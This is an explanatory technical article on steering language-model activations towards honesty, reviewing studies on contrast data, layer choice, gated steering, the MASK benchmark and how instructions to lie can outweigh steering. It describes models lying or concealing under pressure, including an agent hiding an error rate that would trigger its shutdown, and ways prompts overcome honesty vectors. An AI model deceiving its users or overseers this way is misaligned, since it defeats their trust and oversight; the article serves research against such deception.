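# Robustness of Honesty Steering to Prompts That Push for Deception and to Further Fine-Tuning

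## What honesty steering is and what it would mean for it to hold up

Honesty steering is a technique for getting a large language model to state what it believes by changing its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes long lists of activations for each one. Part of the difference between an honest answer and a deceptive one shows up as a fairly consistent direction in these activations, and steering pushes them along that direction. Steering doesn't change the prompt or, in its basic form, the model's weights, which are the parameters learned in training.

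*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal as a "truth serum for AIs", a method that makes any model truthful to the best of its knowledge. Researchers disagree about how close steering comes to this. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the best techniques were prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on general anti-deception data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains from steering. Herbster and colleagues attribute much of the earlier disappointment to poor training data for the steering direction and a poor choice of layer.

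### Honesty and accuracy

A model is honest when its statements agree with its beliefs, and accurate when its beliefs are true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%, as an example of a fact a model might lie about. Suppose a model always answers 9% when asked neutrally. The model is inaccurate, but if it also writes 9% in a press release, it is honest. If it writes 4% in a release for a politician who wants a lower figure, it lies. It also lies if it writes 11.4% to please a client who wants a higher figure, even though 11.4% is correct.

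Ren and colleagues measured both properties across 27 models and found that accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 87.3%) while honesty fell (−59.9%). A test that only checks whether answers are correct would therefore tend to rate the less honest models higher. Because the two properties are distinct, honesty steering should not be expected to correct a model's mistaken beliefs, and the model that believes 9% should still answer 9% if the steering works as intended.

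Researchers dispute whether language models have beliefs. Ren and colleagues avoid most of this dispute by defining a belief as the answer a model gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to lie, provided its answers to related questions are consistent with it. Without some such condition, researchers can mistake other false statements for lies. The LessWrong post on *Did you lie?* gives the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue, but it may have come to believe the claim or may produce it by reflex. Cooney, Africa and Irving show in *Did you lie?* that models trained to lie often fail this requirement. If steering makes such a model say "blue" again, the experimenter has changed its output but cannot be sure of having restored honesty.

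### From contrast data to a steering vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, typically with thousands of entries. Each layer in turn reads the vector, computes an update and adds it to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream. At the top, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Because the layers pass information along by addition, an experimenter can add another vector partway up the stack, and every later layer will read it together with the rest.

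Finding the right vector requires contrast data, which are paired examples of honest and dishonest behaviour. Herbster and colleagues used 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Each scenario has two system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user speaks), identical except for a closing line that tells the model either to report truthfully or to deflect. The model answers under both prompts, and the researchers record its activations at a chosen layer and average them over the tokens of each answer.

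The simplest steering vector is then the mean honest activation minus the mean dishonest one. Because the members of a pair share their topic and most of their wording, much of what has nothing to do with honesty cancels out. Herbster and colleagues instead train a classifier to separate the two groups and take its direction, which on Llama-3.3-70B came out close to the difference of means. In either case the basic operation is

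h′ = h + αv

where h is a token's activation at that layer, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength.

If v is the difference between the honest and dishonest means, steering with α = 1 moves an average dishonest activation to the honest mean. Because the same vector is added at every token, an activation that was already honest moves just as far and overshoots that mean. One response is gated steering, which moves only the tokens on the dishonest side of a boundary. Every variant also has a coherence limit, a value of α above which the text becomes repetitive or meaningless.

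### Where the idea came from

Two papers from 2023 set the pattern, though their numbers are dated because they used small models that are now several generations old. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions. They found that a simple classifier reading the model's activations could tell true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model could produce true answers. They then shifted the outputs of selected attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) from the average for false answers towards the average for true ones. This raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B tuned to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. The score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a model cannot score well by answering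 "I have no comment" to everything.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named the wider approach. Later work, such as the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), divides it into reading (finding a concept in the activations) and control (changing it). Zou and colleagues derived their honesty vector from prompts that instructed a model to be honest or dishonest. In a few examples, adding the vector made a model that had been prompted to lie about the world's highest mountain give the right answer, and subtracting it made a model that had been answering honestly lie. For a quantitative test they too used TruthfulQA, where their best method raised the score of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model from 35.9% to 54.0%.

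Gains on TruthfulQA may not be gains in honesty, because the benchmark checks answers against the facts, not against what the model believes. Zou and colleagues argue that they are gains in honesty, because the activations held better answers than the model gave, so the model must have been departing from its own view. This assumes that whatever a classifier can read from the activations is the model's belief. Ren and colleagues define belief by behaviour instead. Under their definition, a model that repeats a misconception when asked a neutral question believes it, so correcting the misconception improves the model's accuracy rather than its honesty.

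The same two papers describe three ways to apply a steering direction. An experimenter can add the vector each time the model produces a token, and can switch it off again. An experimenter can also build the shift into the weights. Li and colleagues point out that their shift is constant for each layer, so it can be stored in the layer's bias terms and the edited model can be distributed on its own. The third way is to train the model to produce the steered activations without the added vector, which Zou and colleagues call Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA).

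LoRRA runs the unmodified model twice on each training text, once with a prompt for honesty and once with a prompt for dishonesty. The difference between the two sets of activations is the contrast vector for that text. LoRRA then trains small add-on matrices, called adapters, to bring the model's activations close to its ordinary activations plus α times this vector. Developers can afterwards merge the adapters into the weights, so they add no computation when the model runs.

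### How MASK scores honesty

The MASK benchmark (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) is meant to measure honesty separately from accuracy. Ren and colleagues assembled 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each example concerns a checkable proposition and normally comes with two kinds of prompt. The belief prompts ask about the proposition neutrally. The pressure prompt sets up a realistic situation, such as drafting a press statement, in which telling the truth would interfere with the task.

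The model answers the pressure prompt. It also answers the neutral question three times, plus two indirect questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. It counts as having a belief only if its answers to these questions agree. A second language model converts each reply into a value for the proposition, such as "above 5%", and a program compares the value stated under pressure with the value believed. If they differ, the model has lied. Ren and colleagues also labelled 150 examples by hand, and their verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time, which is decent but leaves roughly one verdict in seven open to question.

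Models under pressure often hedge or refuse, and sometimes they have no consistent belief to contradict. MASK records these cases separately from lies, and its main honesty score, 1 − P(lie), counts every example without a lie. Llama-3.3-70B was openly honest on 24.7% of examples and lied on 44.9%. The other 30.4% were evasions or missing beliefs, which bring its score up to 55.1%. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, is the extreme case. It lied less than any other model tested (13.1%) and so scored 86.9%, but it was openly honest only 13.9% of the time.

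So a steering vector that only made a model vaguer would raise its MASK score. Readers have to check which figure a study reports, because the label can be misleading. Herbster and colleagues describe their MASK score as the fraction of honest answers, but their unsteered Llama-3.3-70B gets 53.6%, which is close to 55.1% and far from 24.7%, so the score very probably includes evasions. MASK also doesn't count leaving out a damaging fact as lying. Herbster and colleagues' own scenarios do penalise such omissions, so honesty rates from the two measure different things.

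### What it would mean to hold up

A steering vector may work under the conditions in which it was made but fail under others. Three changes in conditions matter most to someone deciding whether to rely on it.

A prompt may push against the steering, either by giving the model a reason to lie (a pressure prompt) or by telling it outright to deceive or conceal (an order to lie). A vector that withstands pressure prompts might still fail against orders to lie. The two are hard to separate in practice. Ren and colleagues screened out prompts that explicitly instruct a model to lie, but some MASK examples ask the model to produce disinformation or continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and Herbster and colleagues classify the benchmark as a setting where dishonesty is instructed.

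The input may also differ from the contrast data. A direction from 50 conversations about an assistant's own mistakes could be a direction for admitting mistakes, and have little effect when the model invents a statistic.

Developers also routinely fine-tune models, which shifts the activations that a previously computed steering vector is applied to. If the steering edit is in the weights, further training can alter the edit itself. The relevant measure is then preservation, the share of the effect that survives.

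Raw gains are hard to compare across such tests, because deceptive prompts do more damage to some models than to others. A better measure is recovery, the share of the lost honesty that steering restores:

recovery = (steered − deceptive baseline) / (honest baseline − deceptive baseline)

The honest baseline is the unsteered model's score when prompted to be honest, and the deceptive baseline is its score when prompted to deceive. Herbster and colleagues report the scores for Llama-3.3-70B on a judge's scale from 0 to 100. The honest baseline is 93, the deceptive baseline is 24, and their three steering methods score between 62 and 77 under the deceptive prompt. The best method's recovery is (77 − 24) / (93 − 24), or about 77%, and the weakest method's is about 55%. A recovery of zero means that steering did not change the score, and a negative value means that steering lowered it. The measure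 is unreliable when the two baselines are close, because a small error in either one then changes the result a lot.

Recovery, like most figures in this field, is an average. An average of 77 could come from a model that hedges slightly in every answer, or from one that discloses everything in most conversations and deceives completely in the rest. Worst-case robustness is how well steering works on the prompts where it is least effective. It is the relevant standard when a single successful deception is enough to cause the harm.

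Ren and colleagues tested unsteered models by running each pressure prompt ten times and counting an example as a lie if the model lied in any run. GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of examples in a single run and on 63.0% under the ten-run measure. If every example had carried the same 44.5% chance on each run, the second figure would have been above 99%, so the model must lie repeatedly on some prompts and hardly ever on others. Steering could therefore improve average honesty without affecting the prompts that reliably produce lies, if all the gain came from prompts where the model lies only sometimes. Repeating a fixed prompt ten times is also a mild test, because someone who wants the model to lie can rewrite the prompt after each failure and would probably succeed more often.

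## Choices in building the vector that affect its robustness

Anyone who builds a steering vector must choose the contrast data, the layer, the rule for moving activations and the steering strength. Researchers have seldom varied one of these while holding the others fixed, so some of the evidence on how each affects robustness is indirect.

### Contrast data

The smallest set of contrast data uses a single pair of instructions. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) starts from a pair used in earlier work, which tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. The researchers feed the model the same factual statement, such as one about blue whales, under each instruction and record the activations without having the model write anything.

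*AntiPaSTO* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that stop before the model answers and differ in a persona phrase such as "You are honest". The reasoning is that if two prompts lead to different answers, some of the information that selects the answer must already be present at the end of the prompt. This avoids generating and labelling responses, but some of the relevant information may be at earlier tokens, which the method doesn't use.

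At the other end, Herbster and colleagues' 50 scenarios use responses that the model itself wrote. There is little direct evidence that this makes a better honesty vector, but supplied responses have a known weakness. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) tested a procedure in which a second model edits an ordinary response to show the target behaviour. This only works if the original response didn't already show it. In one pair, about whether the model would let itself be switched off to save a person, both versions hedged in nearly the same words, so there was little contrast to extract. Pairs from the two ends of the behaviour scale gave better vectors. The behaviours tested included sycophancy and hallucination but not lying, though a model's ordinary account of its own mistake could easily be half evasive too.

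A more contested choice is whether to use contrast data in which the model was told to deceive or data in which it chose to. Glover, in *Caught and Corrected*, a post from the company CapSen AI, objects to using instructed deception. If every dishonest response comes from a model told to lie, the difference between the honest and dishonest groups contains both deception and obedience to the instruction, and subtracting one group's average from the other's cannot separate them. A vector that mostly encoded obedience could do well in tests that used similar instructions but fail when a model hides its own error unprompted.

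Glover therefore wrote 48 scenarios in which a model finds an inconvenient fact and someone then asks about it. In one, a sales assistant's product has a defect. No prompt tells the model to lie, but all four models (three sizes of Google's Gemma-3, and Llama-3.3-70B) lied in a substantial fraction of runs. Another model graded about 6,900 responses, and the vector is a difference of means.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds of data directly on Llama-3.1-70B. The ordered prompts state a fact and tell the model to answer deceptively, either by fabrication (inventing something false) or by omission. The self-chosen prompts only supply a motive, for example that reporting a factory injury will bring a stop-work order. Luikham made vectors from both and applied each to both kinds of prompt. A judge model scored the answers for deception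 from 0 to 100, so lower is better:

| Deception tested | Unsteered | Vector from ordered deception | Vector from self-chosen deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Ordered omission | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |
| Self-chosen fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Self-chosen omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |

The last row is the clearest evidence against Glover's argument. These prompts contain no order, so a vector that encoded only obedience to orders should have had little effect. But the vector from ordered deception cut omission almost as much as the vector from self-chosen deception did. Six random vectors at the same strength left the score between 44.7 and 59.9, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the drop.

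The first two rows are harder to interpret because Luikham's ordered prompts all use the same short instruction for each kind of deception, and the vector that works best against that instruction was built from data containing it. The vector may work partly by cancelling that particular sentence. Luikham did not test other wordings, but someone trying to make the model lie would choose their own.

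Glover's concern looks better founded for detection. Luikham also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property from the activations. Probes trained on self-chosen deception were 98% accurate on ordered deception, while those trained on ordered deception were 89% accurate on self-chosen deception. When a probe also had to classify the type of deception, the one trained on ordered deception recognised only 16% of self-chosen fabrications. So the best data for detecting deception may not be the best for correcting it.

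The best token position also differs between steering and detection. Vectors taken from the last token of the prompt, before the model begins to answer, steered best, but a probe at that position barely detected self-chosen deception (53% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%).

The two studies therefore conflict. Glover averaged activations over the answer and reports that the resulting vector overrides an explicit order to conceal in most runs. Luikham's nearest equivalent, a self-chosen vector taken from response tokens, only lowered the deception score to 60.0 when the model was ordered to fabricate. When the model was ordered to omit information, the vector raised the score to 95.2 and the text became incoherent. The models and scenarios differ slightly, but the most obvious possible explanation is the method of application. Glover added the vector at a single layer, while Luikham added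 one at each of 14 consecutive layers, some of which may have been unsuitable. Nobody has yet tested both vectors under the same procedure, so it is too early to call either kind of data more robust in general.

The wording of the instructions may matter more than any of this. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair (two system prompts), the facts, the tokens and the layer. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the facts explained 2.5%. On the MASK examples about known facts, the default pair produced an AUC of 0.374. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random deceptive response above a random honest one, so this is worse than guessing. A pair written about lying under pressure reached 0.697, though this is somewhat inflated because the researchers tried all their targeted pairs on each test set and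 reported the best.

These results concern detection, and Luikham's experiments suggest that they may not carry over to steering. But a steering vector comes from the same kind of contrast, so the wording of the instructions probably matters there too. A weak vector from one pair of instructions is therefore little evidence about whether honesty steering can work on that model.

### Layer and token position

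The choice of layer also matters more for steering than for detection. Glover could detect deception with the vector at 17 to 60 layers, depending on the model, but adding the vector restored honesty at only 3 to 9. In the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, the layers where steering worked formed two narrow bands around layers 14 and 16. Adding the vector at the wrong layer either had no effect or made the text incoherent.

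A direction that can be used to detect deception may not be useful for steering. *Caught in the Act* (2025) found that probe accuracy is close to chance in early layers and highest in the middle ones. It also found many directions that encode deception, from 20 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to nearly 100 in larger models. Some of these may only reflect the deception without influencing what the model writes next.

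A direction that detects lies very well may still fail to steer a model. In *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), directions taken from role-play lies let a probe trained on one family of models detect lies in others, with a mean AUC of 0.933. But adding the deception direction to honest runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B produced no coherent lies in eight attempts, and subtracting it from deceptive runs restored the truth in none of eight. Steering was tested on only one small model with few attempts, so the result can't show whether the direction, the layer or the model's size caused the failure.

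Herbster and colleagues tested every layer of two models by steering at each one. The best layer was near 26 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, about a third of the way up, and near 32 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B, about halfway up. A builder therefore can't reuse one model's best layer in another, even as a proportion of depth. It also isn't safe to pick the layer where honest and dishonest activations are furthest apart, because in Llama that separation peaks around layer 32, about six layers above the best layer for steering. The search need not take much compute, since the middle layers did best for every method and a small set of test prompts is enough to tell good layers from bad ones.

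Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of layer explained only 2.7% of the variance in their probes' performance. They tested three layers and measured detection, which works across a broad band of layers, so their finding doesn't contradict the steering results.

Another choice is which tokens to steer. Herbster and colleagues compared steering every token, including those in the prompt, with steering only the tokens the model generates. Under a system prompt that told Llama to deflect, their best method scored 77 for honesty when they steered every token and 42 when they steered only the generated ones. They suggest that steering the prompt's activations weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to answer.

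### The rule for moving activations

Herbster and colleagues' three methods move each token along the same direction, but by different amounts. Let v̂ be that direction scaled to length one. A token's projection, ρ = h · v̂, is its position along the direction, and higher values are more honest. The classifier that supplied the direction also supplies a boundary, m, between the honest and dishonest sides. The mean projections of the honest and dishonest responses are μ⁺ and μ⁻, and the standard deviation of the honest projections is σ⁺.

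Fixed steering, which the paper calls Steer-With-Fixed-Coefficient (SwFC), is the basic operation h + αv with v written out:

h′ = h + α(μ⁺ − μ⁻)v̂

Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) is a form of gated steering that sends every token on the dishonest side to one target value, s:

h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m, where s = μ⁺ + ασ⁺

Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) has the same gate but reflects the token across the boundary, so that the size of the move depends on how far the token was on the wrong side:

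h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m

As a hypothetical example, suppose the boundary is at 0, the dishonest mean at −2 and the honest mean at 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Take a strongly dishonest token at −3, a borderline one at −0.2 and an honest one at 3. With α = 1, fixed steering adds 4 to each. StTP moves the two tokens with negative values to 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. StMP moves the strongly dishonest token by 2 × (0 + 3) = 6, to 3, and the borderline token by only 0.4.

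Herbster and colleagues chose much higher strengths for honesty in Llama: α = 4 for fixed steering, 36 for StTP and 4 for StMP. The table gives the projections at both settings.

| Token | Before | Fixed, α = 1 | StTP, α = 1 | StMP, α = 1 | Fixed, α = 4 | StTP, α = 36 | StMP, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly dishonest | −3 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 13 | 20 | 21 |
| Borderline | −0.2 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 15.8 | 20 | 1.4 |
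| Honest | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 19 | 3 | 3 |

At the higher strengths, fixed steering pushes the honest token from 3 to 19, far outside the range of ordinary honest text, while both gated rules leave it unchanged. StTP moves the borderline token as far as 20 but leaves a token just above zero where it is. This jump can damage ordinary answers in a model whose neutral text falls near or below the boundary, as Llama's does. StMP has no such jump because its correction shrinks to zero at the boundary.

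An α of 36 places the target 36 standard deviations beyond the honest mean. This is less extreme than it sounds, because the standard deviation is that of averages over whole responses, which vary less than single tokens do. StTP also leaves many tokens unsteered, and its average displacement over the opening of each response was only about a third of that under fixed steering.

Gating leaves a deceptive token uncorrected if it falls on the honest side of the classifier's boundary, whereas fixed steering would still move it. How often this happens depends on how cleanly the classifier separates honest and deceptive tokens. The two groups overlap more in Qwen than in Llama. On Qwen, fixed steering scored 80 for honesty, ahead of StTP at 66 and StMP at 54. On Llama, it scored two points below StTP.

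The overlap also affects the direction itself. The classifier's direction and the plain difference of means had an average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) of 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen. The choice between these two methods could therefore matter in a hard case, even though it makes little difference in an easy one.

Gated steering's tolerance of different settings is a stronger argument for it than its higher honesty scores. Herbster and colleagues found that small changes in layer or strength sharply reduced the performance of fixed steering, while the gated rules worked over a wider range. This tolerance may matter more than a few points on an honesty score to a builder who can't tune the settings for every deployment.

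### Steering strength and the coherence limit

Studies do not measure α on a common scale. In Herbster and colleagues' fixed steering, one unit is the gap between the honest and dishonest means. Luikham applied normalised vectors at 14 layers at once, so a strength of 1.0 there is a quite different intervention. In each case, the builder has to find the coherence limit by experiment.

Glover gives examples from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, for which the best usable steering strength was α = 1.2. In one, an agent's measured error rate is 12.0%, far above the 5% at which its operators would shut it down. When the prompt applied pressure and ordered concealment, the unsteered model described a slight uptick and a standard rate of 3.2%. With α = 1.2, it reported the 12.0% but added that this appeared to be a measurement error. With α = 2.0, it stopped answering the question and repeated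 sentences about needing to cover something up.

A second example shows that steering a model towards disclosure can make it overstate a problem, even before the text breaks down. In the scenario, a battery has a confirmed defect that makes it lose about 40% of its capacity in six months. At α = 1.2 the steered sales assistant admitted the defect, but it also told the customer that the battery "degrades completely" and was "unfixable". Neither claim follows from the facts in the scenario. The grader rated the answer 0% deceptive, presumably because the answer concealed nothing. A grader that looks only for concealment will miss this kind of overstatement.

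The strength required to reduce deception depends on the prompt. At half strength (0.5), Luikham's ordered vector cut self-chosen omission from 49.7 to 25.6, but ordered fabrication was still at 66.5. Full strength (1.0) reduced it to 6.9. A builder who tuned the strength on mild pressure prompts could easily choose one too low to work against a direct order. The text began to deteriorate above 1.0, so there was also little room to increase the strength further.

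Greater steering strength also doesn't always reduce deception, even while the text stays readable. With a vector taken from response tokens of ordered deception, self-chosen omission fell from 49.7 without steering to 26.3 at full strength, then rose to 61.1 at a strength of 1.5. The judge still gave the answers at 1.5 a coherence score of 92 out of 100.

Herbster and colleagues chose the layer and strength that gave the highest honesty score while keeping coherence at 90% or more of its level under an honest prompt. In Llama that level was 95, so the minimum was 85.5, and StTP came close to it with 87. On both models, the strengths they chose for both gated rules were the highest they tried. Their results may therefore understate what gated steering can do, and they don't show at what strength it would break down.

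Any such coherence floor depends on the judge. Luikham checked the judge model against human ratings and found it too lenient on damaged text. Among answers that the judge scored below 90 for coherence, the judge's average score was about 50 and the human average was about 24. A builder who relies on a similar judge could set the steering strength too high without noticing.

### Training under adversarial prompts

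If a vector has to withstand prompts that push for deception, developers can include such prompts in the data used to build it. One method uses adapters, as LoRRA does. A developer fine-tunes one adapter on honest responses and another on dishonest ones, subtracts the second set of weight changes from the first, and adds the difference, multiplied by a coefficient, to the model's weights. This is a form of embedded steering (an edit stored in the weights), with the direction lying in weight space instead of the residual stream.

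NiklasTUM's *qwen3.6 27b honesty steering neutral band c8* describes a vector for Qwen3.6-27B whose training used no adversarial prompts. Its coefficient is 8 in the middle half of the model's 64 layers and 15% of that in the layers on either side. NiklasTUM also made a version that trains both adapters under adversarial system prompts, so the honest adapter learns to answer honestly while the prompt pushes it to deceive. That version uses a coefficient of 4 in the middle layers.

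In the developer's own test on 112 scenarios with an order to conceal, the adversarially trained version scored 92.5 out of 100 for honesty and the neutral one 82.8. The adversarially trained version's median answer was 29 words, compared with 18 for the neutral one, which suggests that its higher score didn't come from saying less. The honest adapter alone, without subtracting anything or increasing its strength, scored only 57.8.

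The two versions differ in both coefficient and training prompts, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts. Training against pressure could plausibly produce a direction that holds up better under pressure, and the higher score at half the coefficient is consistent with this. The test covers only one kind of honesty scenario and relies on a judge model, and the developer did not measure how the edit affects general capability.

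## How an instruction can outweigh a steering vector

An instruction to lie, like a steering vector, works by changing a model's activations. The instruction's effect enters the residual stream with the rest of the prompt, and the honesty steering vector then pushes in the opposite direction. Measuring both effects on the same scale helps predict which will prevail.

### A simple model in log-odds

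Percentages are a poor scale for this because they stop at 0 and 100. A common alternative is log-odds, or the logit, which is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P). A logit of 0 corresponds to 50%, 3 to about 95% and −3 to about 5%. The simplest assumption is that each influence adds or subtracts a fixed amount:

logit P(honest) = b + kα − e

Here b is the model's tendency to be honest when it is not under pressure, α is the steering strength, k is the effect of one unit of steering strength, and e is the force of the instruction to lie. The table uses invented values: b = 3, k = 1.5, and e = 6.

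| Steering strength α | Honest answers without the order | Honest answers with the order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% |
| 1 | 99% | 18% |
| 2 | over 99% | 50% |
| 3 | over 99% | 82% |
| 4 | over 99% | 95% |

The instruction alone cuts honest answers from 95% to 5%. A steering strength of α = 2 brings them back to 50%, and α = 4 (e divided by k) cancels the instruction completely. If the text becomes incoherent above α = 2, steering can raise honest answers only to 50% while keeping the text coherent, even though the vector points in the right direction and works as intended.

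Without an instruction to deceive, the model already scores near the maximum (middle column), so a weak vector and a strong one produce similar scores. A test without that instruction is therefore a poor measure of robustness.

The coherence limit restricts only the person applying the steering, so whoever writes the prompt can still give a more forceful order. If that order raises e to 9, honesty at α = 2 falls back to 5%. But the instruction doesn't always prevail. Glover's vector overcame an order to conceal in most runs while the text was still coherent, so in this model's terms kα was large enough to outweigh the instruction.

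### Evidence that the two effects add

The closest test of this model comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. Instead of orders to lie, their prompts contained up to 128 worked examples of a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one, answering yes or no to whether it would say a given statement. They then asked the language model a new question of the same kind while steering it towards or away from the persona, and measured the probability it gave to the answer that matched the persona. Steering away from the persona while the examples push towards it is the nearest parallel to honesty steering under a deceptive prompt.

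Bigelow and colleagues treat the examples as evidence and steering as a change in the model's prior, meaning how likely the persona was before any evidence. Bayes' rule makes the two add in log-odds:

log-odds of the persona = am + b + γN^(1−δ)

N is the number of examples, m is the steering strength, and a, b, γ and δ are constants fitted to the data. The exponent is below 1 because each additional example adds less than the one before.

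The steering term assumes that the model represents the persona as a direction d in the activations, and that the log-odds depend on how far an activation lies along d. Adding m times d then raises the log-odds by m times the squared length of d, regardless of the prompt. This holds only if other concepts lie in directions nearly perpendicular to d.

For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions had an average correlation with the measured probabilities of 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. With many examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B matched the persona almost every time at every strength in the range where steering worked normally, so a long enough prompt could outweigh the vector.

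The formula also gives the number of examples needed to overcome the steering. Because each example adds less than the last, that number grows faster than the steering. If δ were 0.5, overcoming twice the log-odds would take four times as many examples. Steering can therefore greatly increase the number of examples this kind of attack needs, without ruling it out. The number also depends on the model, since Llama-3.1-70B adopted the personas after only a few examples, while smaller models often required more.

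Additivity fails when the steering is too strong. For the three darkest personas, the formula held for strengths between −3 and 3. For two personas expressing moral nihilism, it held only between −1.5 and 1.5. Beyond these ranges, the probability of a matching answer moved towards 50%, however many examples the prompt contained. This could mislead someone testing honesty with yes-or-no questions. If an order to lie had reduced honest answers to 5%, a vector strong enough to make the model answer at random would raise them to 50% without making the model more honest.

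Steering also had a clear effect in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on the small model phi-4-mini, where k was effectively zero. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, so it may not hold for any single prompt. A single sentence ordering a lie may also affect a model differently from a series of examples. The log-odds model is still only an illustration when applied to orders to lie.

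The assumption most likely to fail is that k is the same for every prompt. Tan and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), found that a vector that works on some inputs can weaken, fail or reverse on others. Suppose k is 3 on half of the prompts and 0 on the other half, with b = 3 and e = 6 as before. At α = 2 the average is again 50%, but the rate is 95% on the first half and 5% on the second. Doubling the strength raises the average only to about 52%, because the vector does nothing on the second half. The average alone therefore can't show whether more strength would help.

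A prompt's effect may also vary within an answer. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measures this effect at each token as the difference between the activations with and without the instruction. Fixed steering adds the same vector at every token. If an instruction to conceal an error rate acted mainly on the token where the model writes the figure, it could outweigh the vector there even though the vector was stronger on average.

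### Later layers can read the order again

The log-odds model counts the instruction's effect once, but the instruction stays in the prompt, and the language model can use it repeatedly through attention, which moves information between tokens. Suppose an experimenter adds an honesty vector at layer 26 of 80, and only to the answer's tokens. The instruction's activations are unchanged, so any later layer can draw on them and add their effect back into the residual stream. This can happen at every token of the answer, though the experimenter also adds the vector at each one.

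Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, traced how an instruction to lie affects the answer in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They told the model to lie and asked it short factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. They then disabled one part of the computation at a time and scored how well the model still lied.

Much of the computation that produced the lie took place at the formatting tokens between the question and the answer. These tokens took in information from the subject of the question at about layer 10, and from the instruction to lie at layers 11 and 12. The last token before the answer took in the result at about layer 13. Blocking either of the first two steps disrupted the lie. Intermediate layers at the formatting tokens were already producing candidate answers such as "Sydney" before the answer began.

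Only a few components carried this information. On questions the model normally answered correctly, disabling 12 of its 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to about the rate of its ordinary mistakes. The instruction to lie was still in the prompt, but the model had largely lost the ability to follow it.

If the model processes the instruction mainly within a narrow band of layers, later layers have little opportunity to undo steering applied just after that band. Huan and colleagues found some support for this. When they steered layers 10 to 14 towards honesty, the later, unsteered layers moved the activations further towards those of truthful answers instead of back towards the lie. But their questions had one-word answers, and a longer answer gives the model many more opportunities to draw on the instruction.

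Herbster and colleagues' comparison of token positions suggests that re-reading matters in longer answers. Their three steering methods recovered 55% to 77% of the honesty that Llama-3.3-70B lost to the deceptive system prompt when applied to every token, including the prompt's, but only 20% to 26% when applied to the answer alone.

Another possible explanation is that the steering starts too late. A model chooses the first token of its answer from the activations at the end of the prompt, so steering that starts with the answer cannot affect that choice. A misleading opening could then lead the model to keep misleading. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could steer the answer while blocking its tokens from attending to the instruction to deceive.

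The gap was smaller in the same comparison for dismissiveness. With a system prompt that made the model cold towards distressed users, compassion scored 25 without steering, 62 when Herbster and colleagues steered only the answer, and 71 to 78 when they steered every token. Changing an answer's tone may depend less on the prompt's activations than disclosing a fact does, so results on tone may not carry over to honesty.

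### Correction in the middle of an answer

A steered model can also change course partway through an answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They gave models 38 requests for explanations, on subjects from mathematics to housekeeping, and steered them towards an unrelated concept at every token they generated. The concept directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features. For each concept, they chose a steering strength at which the first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

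In one example, the model answered a question about probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75, although the second still contained a stray reference to optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. Four smaller models did so in under 1%. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. The result did not depend on the autoencoder, since vectors made from contrasting Wikipedia text gave a rate of 3.6%.

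A model can restart its answer just from reading off-topic text, without detecting interference in its own activations. McKenzie and colleagues showed this by giving off-topic openings to an unsteered copy of the model. The copy restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matched comparison. About 95% of the copy's corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% of the steered model's, so steering makes the correction harder.

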